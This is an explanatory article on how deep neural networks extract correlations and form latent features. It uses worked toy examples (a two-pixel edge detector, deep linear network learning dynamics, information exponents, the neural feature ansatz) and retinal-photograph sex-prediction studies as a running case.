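# How deep learning extracts correlations: latent features, superhuman performance and features humans cannot read

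## What a network, a feature and a correlation are

Deep learning, a branch of machine learning, fits a deep neural network to examples until the network can predict one thing from another, such as a diagnosis from a scan. The network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained such a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It could tell men's eyes from women's with high accuracy, which ophthalmologists could not do, and nobody had specified which parts of the photograph to use.

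The usual explanation is that networks pick up correlations, some too subtle for people to see. Judging this explanation requires a few exact definitions, most of which can be given using a very small network.

### Layers

A camera with two pixels, left (L) and right (R), each either dark (0) or bright (1), can take only four pictures. The classifier should output 1 when the picture contains an edge, meaning one pixel is bright and the other dark, and 0 when the pixels match.

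A network gets from input to output through layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and puts each result through a simple nonlinear function. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, write layer number l as

x^l = φ(W^l x^(l−1) + b^l)

Here x^(l−1) is the list of numbers from the layer below, W^l is a table of weights, b^l is a list of constants called biases, and φ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: φ(z) = max(0, z). The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. Each number in a layer is a unit, and the list of numbers a layer computes is its representation of the input.

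For the two-pixel camera, one hidden layer with two units is enough:

h₁ = max(0, L − R)
h₂ = max(0, R − L)
output = h₁ + h₂

When only the left pixel is bright, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. When both pixels are bright or both are dark, the differences are 0 and so is the output.

The nonlinear step is essential because without it, a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, and no single weighted sum of L and R separates the pictures with an edge from those without. Computer scientists call this the XOR ("exclusive or") problem. *Breaking Through*, a university course text, uses it to show how a hidden layer helps by re-describing the input in new coordinates, where a single weighted sum can separate the two classes. Gabrié and colleagues note that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes. This theorem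 guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Training and testing

The weights come from training on examples. A label is the answer attached to a training example, here "edge" (1) or "no edge" (0). The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) uses a standard version, half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

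new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

The small positive number η is the learning rate.

For example, suppose the two-pixel network starts with random weights, so that h₁ = max(0, 0.6L − 0.2R), h₂ = max(0, −0.4L + 0.3R) and the output is 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂. The first training picture has a bright left pixel and a dark right one, and its label is 1. The network computes h₁ = 0.6, h₂ = 0 and an output of 0.3, so the error is −0.7 and the loss is 0.245. The slope of the loss is −0.42 for the output weight on h₁ and −0.35 for the weight that carries the left pixel into h₁. In one training step with η = 0.1, the output weight rises from 0.5 to 0.542 and the left-pixel weight from 0.6 to 0.635. The other weights do not change, because a small change in any of them would not alter the output for this picture. The output for the same picture is now 0.344, and the loss has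 dropped to 0.215.

If the starting weights are favourable, many such corrections over the four pictures can produce the edge detector described above. No step of the calculation contains a description of an edge. Poplin and colleagues trained their retina network, which had 22 million weights, by the same cycle, known as stochastic gradient descent. The weights started out random. For each image, the network made a prediction, and the training algorithm compared it with the known label and changed the weights slightly.

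With that many weights, a network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore judge a network by its generalisation error, the expected error on items it was not trained on, which they estimate by testing it on data held back from training. Poplin and colleagues tested on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, whose images were not used in training. They also set aside a small "tuning" set and stopped training once performance on it no longer improved.

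The data must be split by the appropriate unit, which for retinal images is the patient. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the retina experiment on a smaller scale and kept all images of each patient in the same partition. Otherwise a network could recognise a patient's left eye after training on the right eye.

Unseen images can also be more or less similar to the training images. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) correctly classified 86.5% of held-back UK Biobank images, but 78.6% of images from a London eye hospital, which were taken with a different camera and often showed disease.

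### Features and latent variables

A feature is a function that turns an input into a number. The brightness of the left pixel is a feature of a two-pixel picture, and so is the total brightness L + R. For photographs of animals, "how furry the image looks" would be a feature if somebody could write down the function. Engineers long designed features by hand, such as a formula for the width of a blood vessel, and left only the final weighting to the computer. In deep learning, training produces both the features and their weighting.

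A latent feature is one that the network forms in its inner layers without anyone having defined it. In the trained edge detector, h₁ is a latent feature. After training, a person can look at the weights and describe h₁ as "brighter on the left". This is easy with two pixels and two hidden units, but it may not be with millions of weights.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in the world that helps produce the data, whereas a latent feature is computed by the network. If the two-pixel camera faces a white wall with a black sliding door, the door's position determines which pixels are dark. No pixel records the position itself, so the position is a latent variable. The feature h₁ matches one state of this variable, since h₁ equals 1 exactly when the door covers the right pixel but not the left. Training does not guarantee such a match, because it changes weights only to lower the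 loss, and a feature that mixes the door's position with a passing shadow may lower it just as well.

### Correlation and dependence

People use "correlation" in a strict and a loose sense, so the claim that networks learn correlations can mean two different things. In the strict sense, correlation is the average product of two standardised quantities. Standardising a quantity means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. This average always lies between −1 and 1. In the loose sense, correlation is any statistical dependence, which means that knowing one quantity changes the probabilities for the other.

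The four pictures, all equally frequent, show the difference.

| Picture | L | R | L − R | h₁ | Label (edge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right bright | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left bright | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both bright | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going down the table, the standardised values of h₁ are −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58, and those of the label are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Their products are 0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and 0.58. The average of these products is 0.58, so the strict correlation between h₁ and the label is fairly strong.

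The plain difference L − R has standardised values of 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0. Their products with the label are 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0, which average to exactly zero, so L − R has no correlation with the label in the strict sense. Yet it determines the label completely, because any difference other than zero means an edge.

A single pixel is even less informative. The chance of an edge is one half whether the left pixel is bright or dark, because the label depends only on the combination of the two pixels.

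The ReLU splits L − R into two halves, h₁ and h₂. Each half correlates with the label in the strict sense, and their sum correlates perfectly. A hidden layer can therefore turn a dependence that no weighted sum could use into features that a weighted sum can use. The statement that a deep network "learns correlations" is true of the raw pixels only in the loose sense of "correlation".

A correlation in either sense doesn't explain why two quantities go together. One possible reason is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the input and the label and so makes them correlate. Suppose the sliding door is usually half open by day, which puts an edge in the picture, and shut at night. Daylight also brightens the whole scene, so total brightness will correlate with the label. A network trained on those pictures may come to rely on brightness and then fail when somebody opens the door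 after dark.

Medical data can contain links of this kind because of how clinics gather patients. A patient's age does not alter the patient's sex, but if the men in a collection happen to be older, a network can score well on sex by estimating age. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues guarded against this in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), where they trained networks on images of diabetic patients' eyes. They chose 2,967 images in which the men and women were closely matched on age, ethnicity, severity of eye disease and long-term blood sugar. Matching removes only the confounders that researchers have thought of and measured.

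### Scores

A common measure of performance in this field is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If the two-pixel camera records shades of grey, the network's output becomes a score between 0 and 1. Suppose three pictures contain an edge and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two have no edge and score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one picture with an edge and one without. The picture with the edge scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

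People can be tested on the same scale. In 2023 Delavari and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one male and one female, and asked them to pick the male eye. They were right 51.62% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. The group's own network reached AUCs of 0.658 and 0.728 on two sets of unseen images, and that of Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97. These tests used different photographs, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The Delavari network was also trained on far fewer images, about 3,300 compared with nearly 1.8 million for the Poplin network.

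Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. It is useful because plain accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. If 90 of 100 pictures contain no edge, a program that always outputs "no edge" is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. The two measures are close when the classes are similar in size. On UK Biobank images, the network of Korot and colleagues correctly classified 88.8% of one sex and 83.6% of the other. Its balanced accuracy was 86.2% and its plain accuracy was 86.5%.

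### Three claims in one

The statement that networks find correlations people cannot see combines three claims: networks find correlations, these correlations can take a network past human performance, and people cannot read some of the features involved. Each claim needs separate evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, the edge detector finds a dependence in its data, but any person could match its performance, and both of its hidden features have plain English names.

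The easiest of these claims to test is that networks find correlations in the loose sense. Delavari and colleagues trained a second copy of their network after randomly shuffling the "male" and "female" labels, which broke the link between photographs and labels but left the photographs unchanged. The copy scored 0.480 on the test set, close to guessing, compared with 0.658 for the original network. The original's success therefore came from a real dependence between photograph and label. This test does not show whether that dependence reflects a difference in anatomy or a confounder, or whether networks ever learn more than dependence.

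Claims that a network outperforms people require a fair comparison, in which both judge the same cases and the people have had reason to learn the task. The retina result is weaker than it looks because nobody trains ophthalmologists to tell a patient's sex from the retina, since they can ask the patient. Their score reflects what the profession has learned to look for and is weak evidence of the limits of human sight. A network might also outperform people using features that everybody can see, by weighing many of them more consistently than a person would.

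A feature that people cannot read may be one that nobody has named yet or one that nobody could name. Some of the differences between male and female retinas were of the first kind. After a lesson on newly discovered differences, ophthalmologists and laypeople alike identified the sex correctly about 66% of the time, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue for the stronger claim that standard image collections are full of features that predict the label very well but are brittle, and for that reason incomprehensible to people.

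## How training picks out correlations

When Delavari and colleagues shuffled the "male" and "female" labels of their retinal photographs, the network they trained scored no better than guessing. This happened because the label appears in only one term of the formula for the gradient, and that term is an average product, much like a correlation.

### Where the label enters

Take a single neuron with output f, a weight w and the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the label. For one example, the slope of the loss is the error times the derivative of the output with respect to the weight, or (f − y) × ∂f/∂w. The slope of −0.35 in the earlier two-pixel example had this form: an error of −0.7 times a derivative of 0.5. Averaging over all examples, written E[...], and multiplying out the bracket gives

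average slope = E[f × ∂f/∂w] − E[y × ∂f/∂w]

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that E[f × ∂f/∂w] can be calculated without the labels. The labels enter the slope only through E[y × ∂f/∂w], the label term, which is subtracted. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, so a positive label term pushes the weight up. The same split applies to every weight in a deep network if f stands for the output of the whole network.

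In a linear neuron, which outputs a plain weighted sum, the derivative for each weight is simply the input that the weight multiplies. The label term is then E[y × x], the average product of label and input. If both are standardised, this is exactly their strict correlation. (Ilyas and colleagues define a "useful" feature by the same kind of average product.)

A ReLU neuron differs because its derivative equals the input on examples where the neuron is active and zero on all others. Its label term is therefore an average product over the active examples only. Two neurons with different weights are active on different examples, so they pick up different correlations from the same data. Each neuron's correlation also changes as its weights change.

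Shuffling the labels does not change E[f × ∂f/∂w]. On average, it changes the label term to E[y] × E[∂f/∂w], which depends on how common each label is but not on which photograph has which label.

### Strong correlations first

The label term gives the direction of a single training step. The whole course of training is best understood for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations that describe their training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* and found that the time needed to learn a correlation is inversely proportional to its strength.

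With one hidden layer, the output of such a network is W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are the two tables of weights. If the learning rate is small, the weights barely move from one example to the next, and their course follows the averages:

τ dW¹/dt = W²ᵀ(Σ_yx − W²W¹Σ_x)
τ dW²/dt = (Σ_yx − W²W¹Σ_x)W¹ᵀ

Here τ sets the unit of time and ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. Σ_yx lists the average product of each output label with each input, and Σ_x lists the average products of the inputs with one another. The equations contain nothing else about the data, so two data sets with the same averages would produce identical training, even if they differed in other ways.

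*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the result with a network that receives the name of a living thing and must output its properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
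| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Apart from a scale factor, this table is Σ_yx. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits it into modes:

Σ_yx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items (v) with a pattern over the properties (u) and has a strength (s), its singular value. Every pattern has length 1. The item patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the property patterns.

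For the table above, the strongest mode (√7, about 2.65) treats all four items alike and mainly represents the property "grows". The next (√3, about 1.73) is positive for the animals and for moving, flying and swimming, and negative for the plants and for roots, bark and petals. The last two modes both have strength 1. One separates the canary from the salmon by flying and swimming, and the other separates the oak from the rose by bark and petals. The broad distinctions are stronger because more entries in the table follow them.

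Under the assumptions listed below, each mode develops independently of the others. Suppose a mode has strength s in the data and the network currently reproduces it with strength a. This a is the product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, and if the two are equal, the result is

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A network with a single table of weights follows τ db/dt = s − b instead, where b is its current strength for the mode. The factor a makes the difference. When a is close to zero, growth is very slow, then it accelerates, and it levels off as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives

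a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. Setting a equal to s/2 shows that the network has half learned the mode at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). The table applies this to two modes of strength 4 and 1, both starting from 0.001, with τ = 1.

| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of weights: half learned | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| Two layers of weights: within 0.001 of the final value | 2.07 | 6.91 |
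| One layer of weights: half learned | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One layer of weights: within 0.001 of the final value | 8.29 | 6.91 |

Saxe and colleagues' formulas give the time a mode takes to come within 0.001 of its final strength as (τ/s) × ln(s/0.001) for two layers and τ × ln(s/0.001) for one. In the two-layer network, these times are twice the half-learned times because the S-shaped learning curve is symmetrical. When the strong mode is half learned in that network, the weak one has reached only 0.008 of its final strength of 1. The two-layer network thus learns the modes one after the other, whereas the one-layer network learns them at the same time.

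This order can produce temporary mistakes. In the animal table, the three modes that involve the salmon contribute 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5 to the network's answer on whether a salmon flies. They add up to zero, the correct answer. But the −0.5 comes from the weakest of the three, the canary–salmon mode. Before the network learns that mode, its answer climbs towards 0.5, although no example paired salmon with flying. A one-layer network never makes this kind of error.

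A narrow hidden layer makes some of these mistakes permanent. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network with N hidden units learns only the N strongest modes. With two hidden units, the network above would learn to distinguish animals from plants, but never a canary from a salmon.

The theory also gives an idea of how faint a pattern can be. Saxe and colleagues hid groups of related items in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties that had no visible structure. Suppose a property occurs with probability p inside a group and q elsewhere. Whether the network finds a group of K items and M properties depends on

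C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × KM/√(1,000 × 1,600)

If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the group at all. Above 1, it learns the group better as C grows. For example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a group of 40 items and 40 properties has a C of about 1.26, which is enough. The group fills only 0.1% of the table, and no single entry reveals it, but the network can find it because training combines the evidence from all 1,600 of the group's slightly unusual entries.

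These results require a small learning rate and small starting weights that are roughly balanced between the two layers. They also assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, which is untrue of the pixels in a photograph. The formulas are for linear networks, and they do not describe a network that has already learned a good deal from other data. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on 32 items arranged in a family tree and found similar learning curves, but warned that the resemblance was "likely to be problem dependent".

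### When no input correlates with the label

Linearity matters a great deal in the edge detector. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two pixels, each −1 if dark and +1 if bright. The label y = x₁x₂ is then +1 when the pixels match and −1 when there is an edge.

In the four pictures shown earlier, neither pixel correlates with the label on its own. Every entry of Σ_yx is therefore zero, so a deep linear network has no modes to learn and would learn nothing however long it trained. The product x₁x₂ equals the label, so a network first has to build that product or something close to it.

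A ReLU neuron can start on this because its derivative already mixes the inputs. Take f = max(0, 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂). It is active exactly when the left pixel is bright, so the derivative for the weight on x₂ is x₂ when x₁ = 1 and zero when x₁ = −1. A single formula for this is

x₂(1 + x₁)/2 = x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2

The derivative now contains the product, and the label term for this weight is 0.5 even though x₂ itself has no correlation with the label, so gradient descent raises the weight from −0.2. If the neuron is trained alone, many small steps bring both weights close to 0.5, and the neuron then outputs 1 when both pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. This feature correlates with the label as strongly as h₁ did in the earlier edge detector, and a second neuron that detects two dark pixels would supply the rest of the correlation.

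### How much data a faint correlation needs

With only two inputs, the neuron's on-off switch happened to match one of the relevant pixels. With many inputs, the switch depends only slightly on each of them, and the useful part of the label term shrinks.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) study this in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They use d independent inputs of ±1, only a few of which affect the label. If the label is the product of k inputs, the label term for the relevant weights starts at around d^(−(k−1)/2), which is about 0.001 for four relevant inputs among 100. An average over n examples typically has a random error of around 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.001 starts to stand out only after about a million examples. This rough calculation agrees with their more careful one, in which training takes on the order of d^(k−1) steps, each with a fresh example.

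The cost falls sharply if the label also depends on simpler combinations. Consider the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The sum involves the same four inputs as the product, but x₁ correlates with the label on its own. Once the network has learned x₁, it needs to add only one more input to learn x₁x₂, and so on up the staircase. Learning the whole sum takes on the order of 100 steps, compared with a million for the product of four alone. Both figures leave out constant factors, which can be large.

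Abbe and colleagues measure how hard a function is to learn by its leap. They write the function as a sum of products of inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to those before it, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the bare product. They conjecture that training on a function with d inputs takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. In one simulation with 100 inputs, the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each containing all the inputs of the one before. The error dropped in stages, with long plateaus between them, as the network learned one product after another.

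For inputs of ±1, the rule remains a conjecture and allows for rare exceptions. The proof covers a class of functions of Gaussian inputs (independent numbers drawn from a bell curve) and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with a modified form of gradient descent.

A statistical query algorithm learns from averages over the data and never handles individual examples. It specifies a function of the input and the label and receives that function's average, accurate to within some tolerance. In a correlational statistical query, the function must be the label multiplied by a function of the input alone. The label term E[y × ∂f/∂w] is such a query as long as the weights do not already depend on the examples in the average.

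For Gaussian inputs, the information exponent measures how hard a target is for correlational queries, as *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) explains. Suppose the label is y = g(z), where z = θ·x is one hidden weighted sum of the inputs, and the learner has to find the direction θ. The simplest method is to average y × x over the data, which gives θ multiplied by the average slope of g. This works for g(z) = z³ but fails for g(z) = z³ − 3z, because the average slope is zero.

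The information exponent p is the lowest degree of any Hermite polynomial of z (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) that correlates with the label. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. If the label is z³, p is 1 because z³ correlates with z. If the label is z³ − 3z, p is 3 because the label correlates with neither z nor z² − 1.

A higher exponent p means that training needs more examples, because a neuron with random weights is nearly perpendicular to θ. The cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√d, and the useful signal in the gradient is proportional to that cosine raised to the power p − 1. For p = 3, the signal is around 1/d, and it takes about d² examples to distinguish it from the noise. In general, gradient descent that uses each example once needs around d^(p−1) examples when p is 3 or more, and around d, up to a logarithmic factor, when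 p is 1 or 2.

According to the standard lower bound, no practical method that relies on correlational queries can do better than about d^(p/2). Lee and colleagues stress that applying this bound to gradient descent is a heuristic, because it treats the random error of an average as the worst possible error and ignores the non-correlational parts of the gradient.

### Getting past correlation

The limit disappears if the algorithm may transform the label. In the earlier example, y = z³ − 3z, the average of y × z is zero but the average of y³ × z is 324, so the cube of the label correlates with the hidden direction. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Here it is 1, while the information exponent of the original label is 3.

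The squared loss contains no cubed labels, but gradient descent can produce them by using the same example twice. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron f = σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth nonlinear function, keeping only the label term. Starting from w = 0 with learning rate η, the first step changes the weights to

w = η σ′(0) y x

On the second step with the same example, the neuron's weighted sum w·x is η σ′(0)|x|²y, a multiple of the label. The derivative σ′ at that point is therefore a function of the label, and so the update contains

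y × σ′(η σ′(0)|x|²y) × x

Writing σ′ as a power series turns this into a sum of terms in y, y², y³ and so on, each multiplied by x. The formula for the gradient is the same as before, but ∂f/∂w now depends on the label as well as the input, because the weights depend on this example's label. This would be of little use with a fresh example, because the weights would depend on a different example's label.

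Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They trained a single ReLU neuron with 5,000 inputs on batches of 15,000 examples. When the target was z³ − 3z, training that reused one batch found part of the hidden direction in two steps, while training on a fresh batch each time found none of it. Both methods failed when the target was the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3. That function has the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the label correlates with z.

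Their theorem disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could not beat the d^(p/2) limit, or its equivalent for leaps. It guarantees only that the neurons start to line up with the hidden directions, not that the network will have a low error on new examples. It also assumes Gaussian inputs, a fixed output layer and a smooth activation function, so it does not cover the ReLU activation used in their own simulations.

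Lee and colleagues closed part of this gap by proving that, for any polynomial g, a two-layer network can reach a low error on new examples after training on around d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares the methods for z³ − 3z with 1,000 inputs, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, each example used once | d² | 1,000,000 |
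| Best method using correlational queries | d^1.5 | about 32,000 |
| Gradient descent with reused batches | d | 1,000 |

The proof requires Gaussian inputs, training one layer at a time and specially chosen activation functions. But in a simulation closer to ordinary practice, a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons also learned this cubic by training repeatedly on the same batch, with a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

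Reusing a batch has little effect if the steps are tiny. The powers of y in the update are multiplied by powers of the learning rate η, so when η is small enough, only the plain correlation is left. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) show in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that as the learning rate of the first step on each batch falls, the amount of data needed rises from the level set by the generative exponent to the level set by the information exponent.

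They also went beyond correlational queries without reusing batches, by updating the output weight first, with a large learning rate, and then the hidden weights. The first update makes the output weight depend on the label, and the second multiplies it by the label again, which produces y². For targets whose square has an information exponent of 1 or 2, such as z³ − 3z, the number of examples needed is then almost proportional to d. This analysis, too, assumes Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on a single hidden direction.

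It is still unclear whether training on a fixed data set, in the limit of infinitely small steps, also finds the harder directions. Dandi and colleagues expect that it would, since it reuses every example constantly. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best guarantees proved so far still depend on the information exponent. But those guarantees are upper limits on the data needed, so Dandi and colleagues could still be right.

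### How literally to take "correlation extractor"

The phrase "training picks out correlations" is literally true of deep linear networks with small learning rates, which can use only average products of inputs and labels. In a nonlinear network that sees each example once and takes small steps, each update follows a correlation between the label and a function that earlier training has shaped. The phrase can still mislead about the result, because such a network can learn y = x₁x₂, where no individual input correlates with the label.

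Ordinary training goes over the same data many times, often with fairly large steps, so it need not be correlational in the strict sense, even within a single step. All of these results are still consistent with calling training correlational in the loose sense, meaning that it extracts statistical dependence, which may or may not reflect a cause. If the label were independent of the input, every transformation of the label would also be independent of the input, and no average over the data could reveal a link that holds for new examples.

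It is harder to say how much the difference matters for real images. The exponents describe inputs with no structure, although Bruna and Hsu report that the information exponent still applies to some distributions close to Gaussian. Nobody has calculated an exponent for predicting a person's sex from a retinal photograph. Poplin and colleagues' network may have relied on many weak correlations of the simplest kind, combinations like x₁x₂, or both.

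## How layers form features nobody labelled

Once a hidden layer has computed a combination such as x₁x₂, the next layer can treat it as an ordinary input and build on it. Suppose the camera gains a middle pixel (M) between the left and right ones. Two units in the first hidden layer compare the middle pixel with its neighbours, and one unit in the second layer combines the results:

a = max(0, M − L)
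b = max(0, M − R)
line = max(0, a + b − 1)

The last unit outputs 1 only when the middle pixel is bright and both neighbours are dark, so it detects a thin bright line. With a wider camera, a third layer could add up the outputs of line detectors at many positions and respond to a line anywhere in the picture.

If the training labels record only whether a window pane is cracked, and cracks look like thin bright lines, training can form features for edges and lines that nobody has labelled. The slope of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight includes the weights above it as factors. Training therefore changes a lower feature in the direction that reduces the loss through the units that already use it, and changes it faster when those units weight it more heavily.

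### Training that leaves the features alone

A network can also fit its examples without forming new features. If it is very wide, or starts with large weights, each weight may need to move only a tiny distance for the outputs to match the labels. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The trained network then stays close to a straight-line approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σⱼ (wⱼ − w₀ⱼ) × sⱼ(x)

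Here sⱼ(x) is the slope of the output with respect to weight j at the starting weights. Each sⱼ is a feature of the input, usually a nonlinear one. The random starting weights determine these features before training begins, and training only sets how much of each to add.

A lazy network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity between x and x′, called the kernel, is the sum of sⱼ(x) × sⱼ(x′) over all weights, where sⱼ(x) is the slope of the network's output for x with respect to weight j. This similarity doesn't depend on the labels. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change the slopes, so the similarity comes to depend on the task.

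In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compared two networks that detected glasses in photographs of faces. They trained every layer of one network but left the first layer of the other at its random starting weights. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained one made significantly fewer errors on new photographs. Its first layer had come to emphasise the pixels where glasses appear.

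A single network can pass from one regime to the other. The same researchers trained a network on 500 pictures of planes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour showed the class. The network first reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training pictures and about 80% on new ones, with almost no change in its features. With further training, the weights on the star grew and accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

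### A formula for what a layer emphasises

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that one formula describes the outcome of feature learning in every layer. They call it the deep neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer):

WᵀW ∝ average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

On the left, W is the layer's table of weights, and WᵀW captures how strongly the layer responds to any change in its input. On the right, ∇f(x) lists the slope of the network's final output with respect to each number that enters the layer. Multiplying this list by itself gives a table of all products of two slopes, and averaging these tables over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. So a layer amplifies the changes in its input that most affect the final output.

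The formula holds exactly for the two-pixel edge detector. With shades of grey, the detector's output is the absolute difference between the pixels, so its slope is 1 for the brighter pixel and −1 for the darker one.

| | Left × left | Left × right | Right × right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel brighter | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right pixel brighter | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average (AGOP) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| WᵀW for the first layer | 2 | −2 | 2 |

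The last row is twice the row above it. The entries of WᵀW cancel when both pixels brighten by the same amount, so the layer does not respond, but they add up when one pixel brightens while the other darkens. The layer has learned to emphasise the difference between the pixels and ignore their total brightness. A plain average of the slopes would not show this, because the slopes of the two kinds of picture cancel while their products do not.

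In four tasks on photographs of faces, the two sides of the formula had a correlation above 0.97 in the first layer. Across 121 tasks on tables of data, the median correlation was above 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the AGOP to find what a network was relying on, and saw that their lipstick detector emphasised the eyes. When they gave every test face the same lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66%, but when they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27.22%.

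The formula does not hold for every network, however. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version of it for deep linear networks with balanced starting weights, in which WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The paper also constructs nonlinear networks that violate the formula while fitting their training data as closely as one likes.

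Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact alternative. It applies to training with weight decay, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. When training has come to rest, the slope of this total for every weight is zero. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇ₕℓ) hᵀ

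Here h is the layer's input and ∇ₕℓ lists the slopes of the loss with respect to that input. The layer's emphasis is again an average product, this time between its input and the direction in which changing the input would lower the loss. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built training settings in which the AGOP is nearly uncorrelated with the real weights while the exact relation still holds. Both formulas require the trained network, so neither can predict from the data alone which features will form.

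However, both can give features to a method that normally has none. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' recursive feature machine fits a kernel method, calculates its AGOP, uses that to stretch the inputs, and repeats the cycle. Trained on 50,000 examples with 50 inputs each and a label that depended on the product of four of them, the machine identified those four. The gain was modest on 120 ordinary tables of data, where Boix-Adsera and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.71% for a fixed kernel, 85.10% with the AGOP and 85.22% with their own formula. One likely reason is that the columns of such tables are already useful features, unlike pixels.

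### Learning without labels

An autoencoder is a network that has to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. For two grey pixels and a middle layer with a single unit, it might work as follows:

1. The encoder computes a code, z = 0.5L + 0.5R.
2. The decoder rebuilds both pixels from the code alone, as L̂ = z and R̂ = z.
3. The loss is (L − L̂)² + (R − R̂)².
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce this loss.

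If L is 0.8 and R is 0.6, the code is 0.7 and the loss is 0.02. Because the picture is its own label, the label term in the gradient now contains average products of pixels with one another, so training extracts the correlations within the input.

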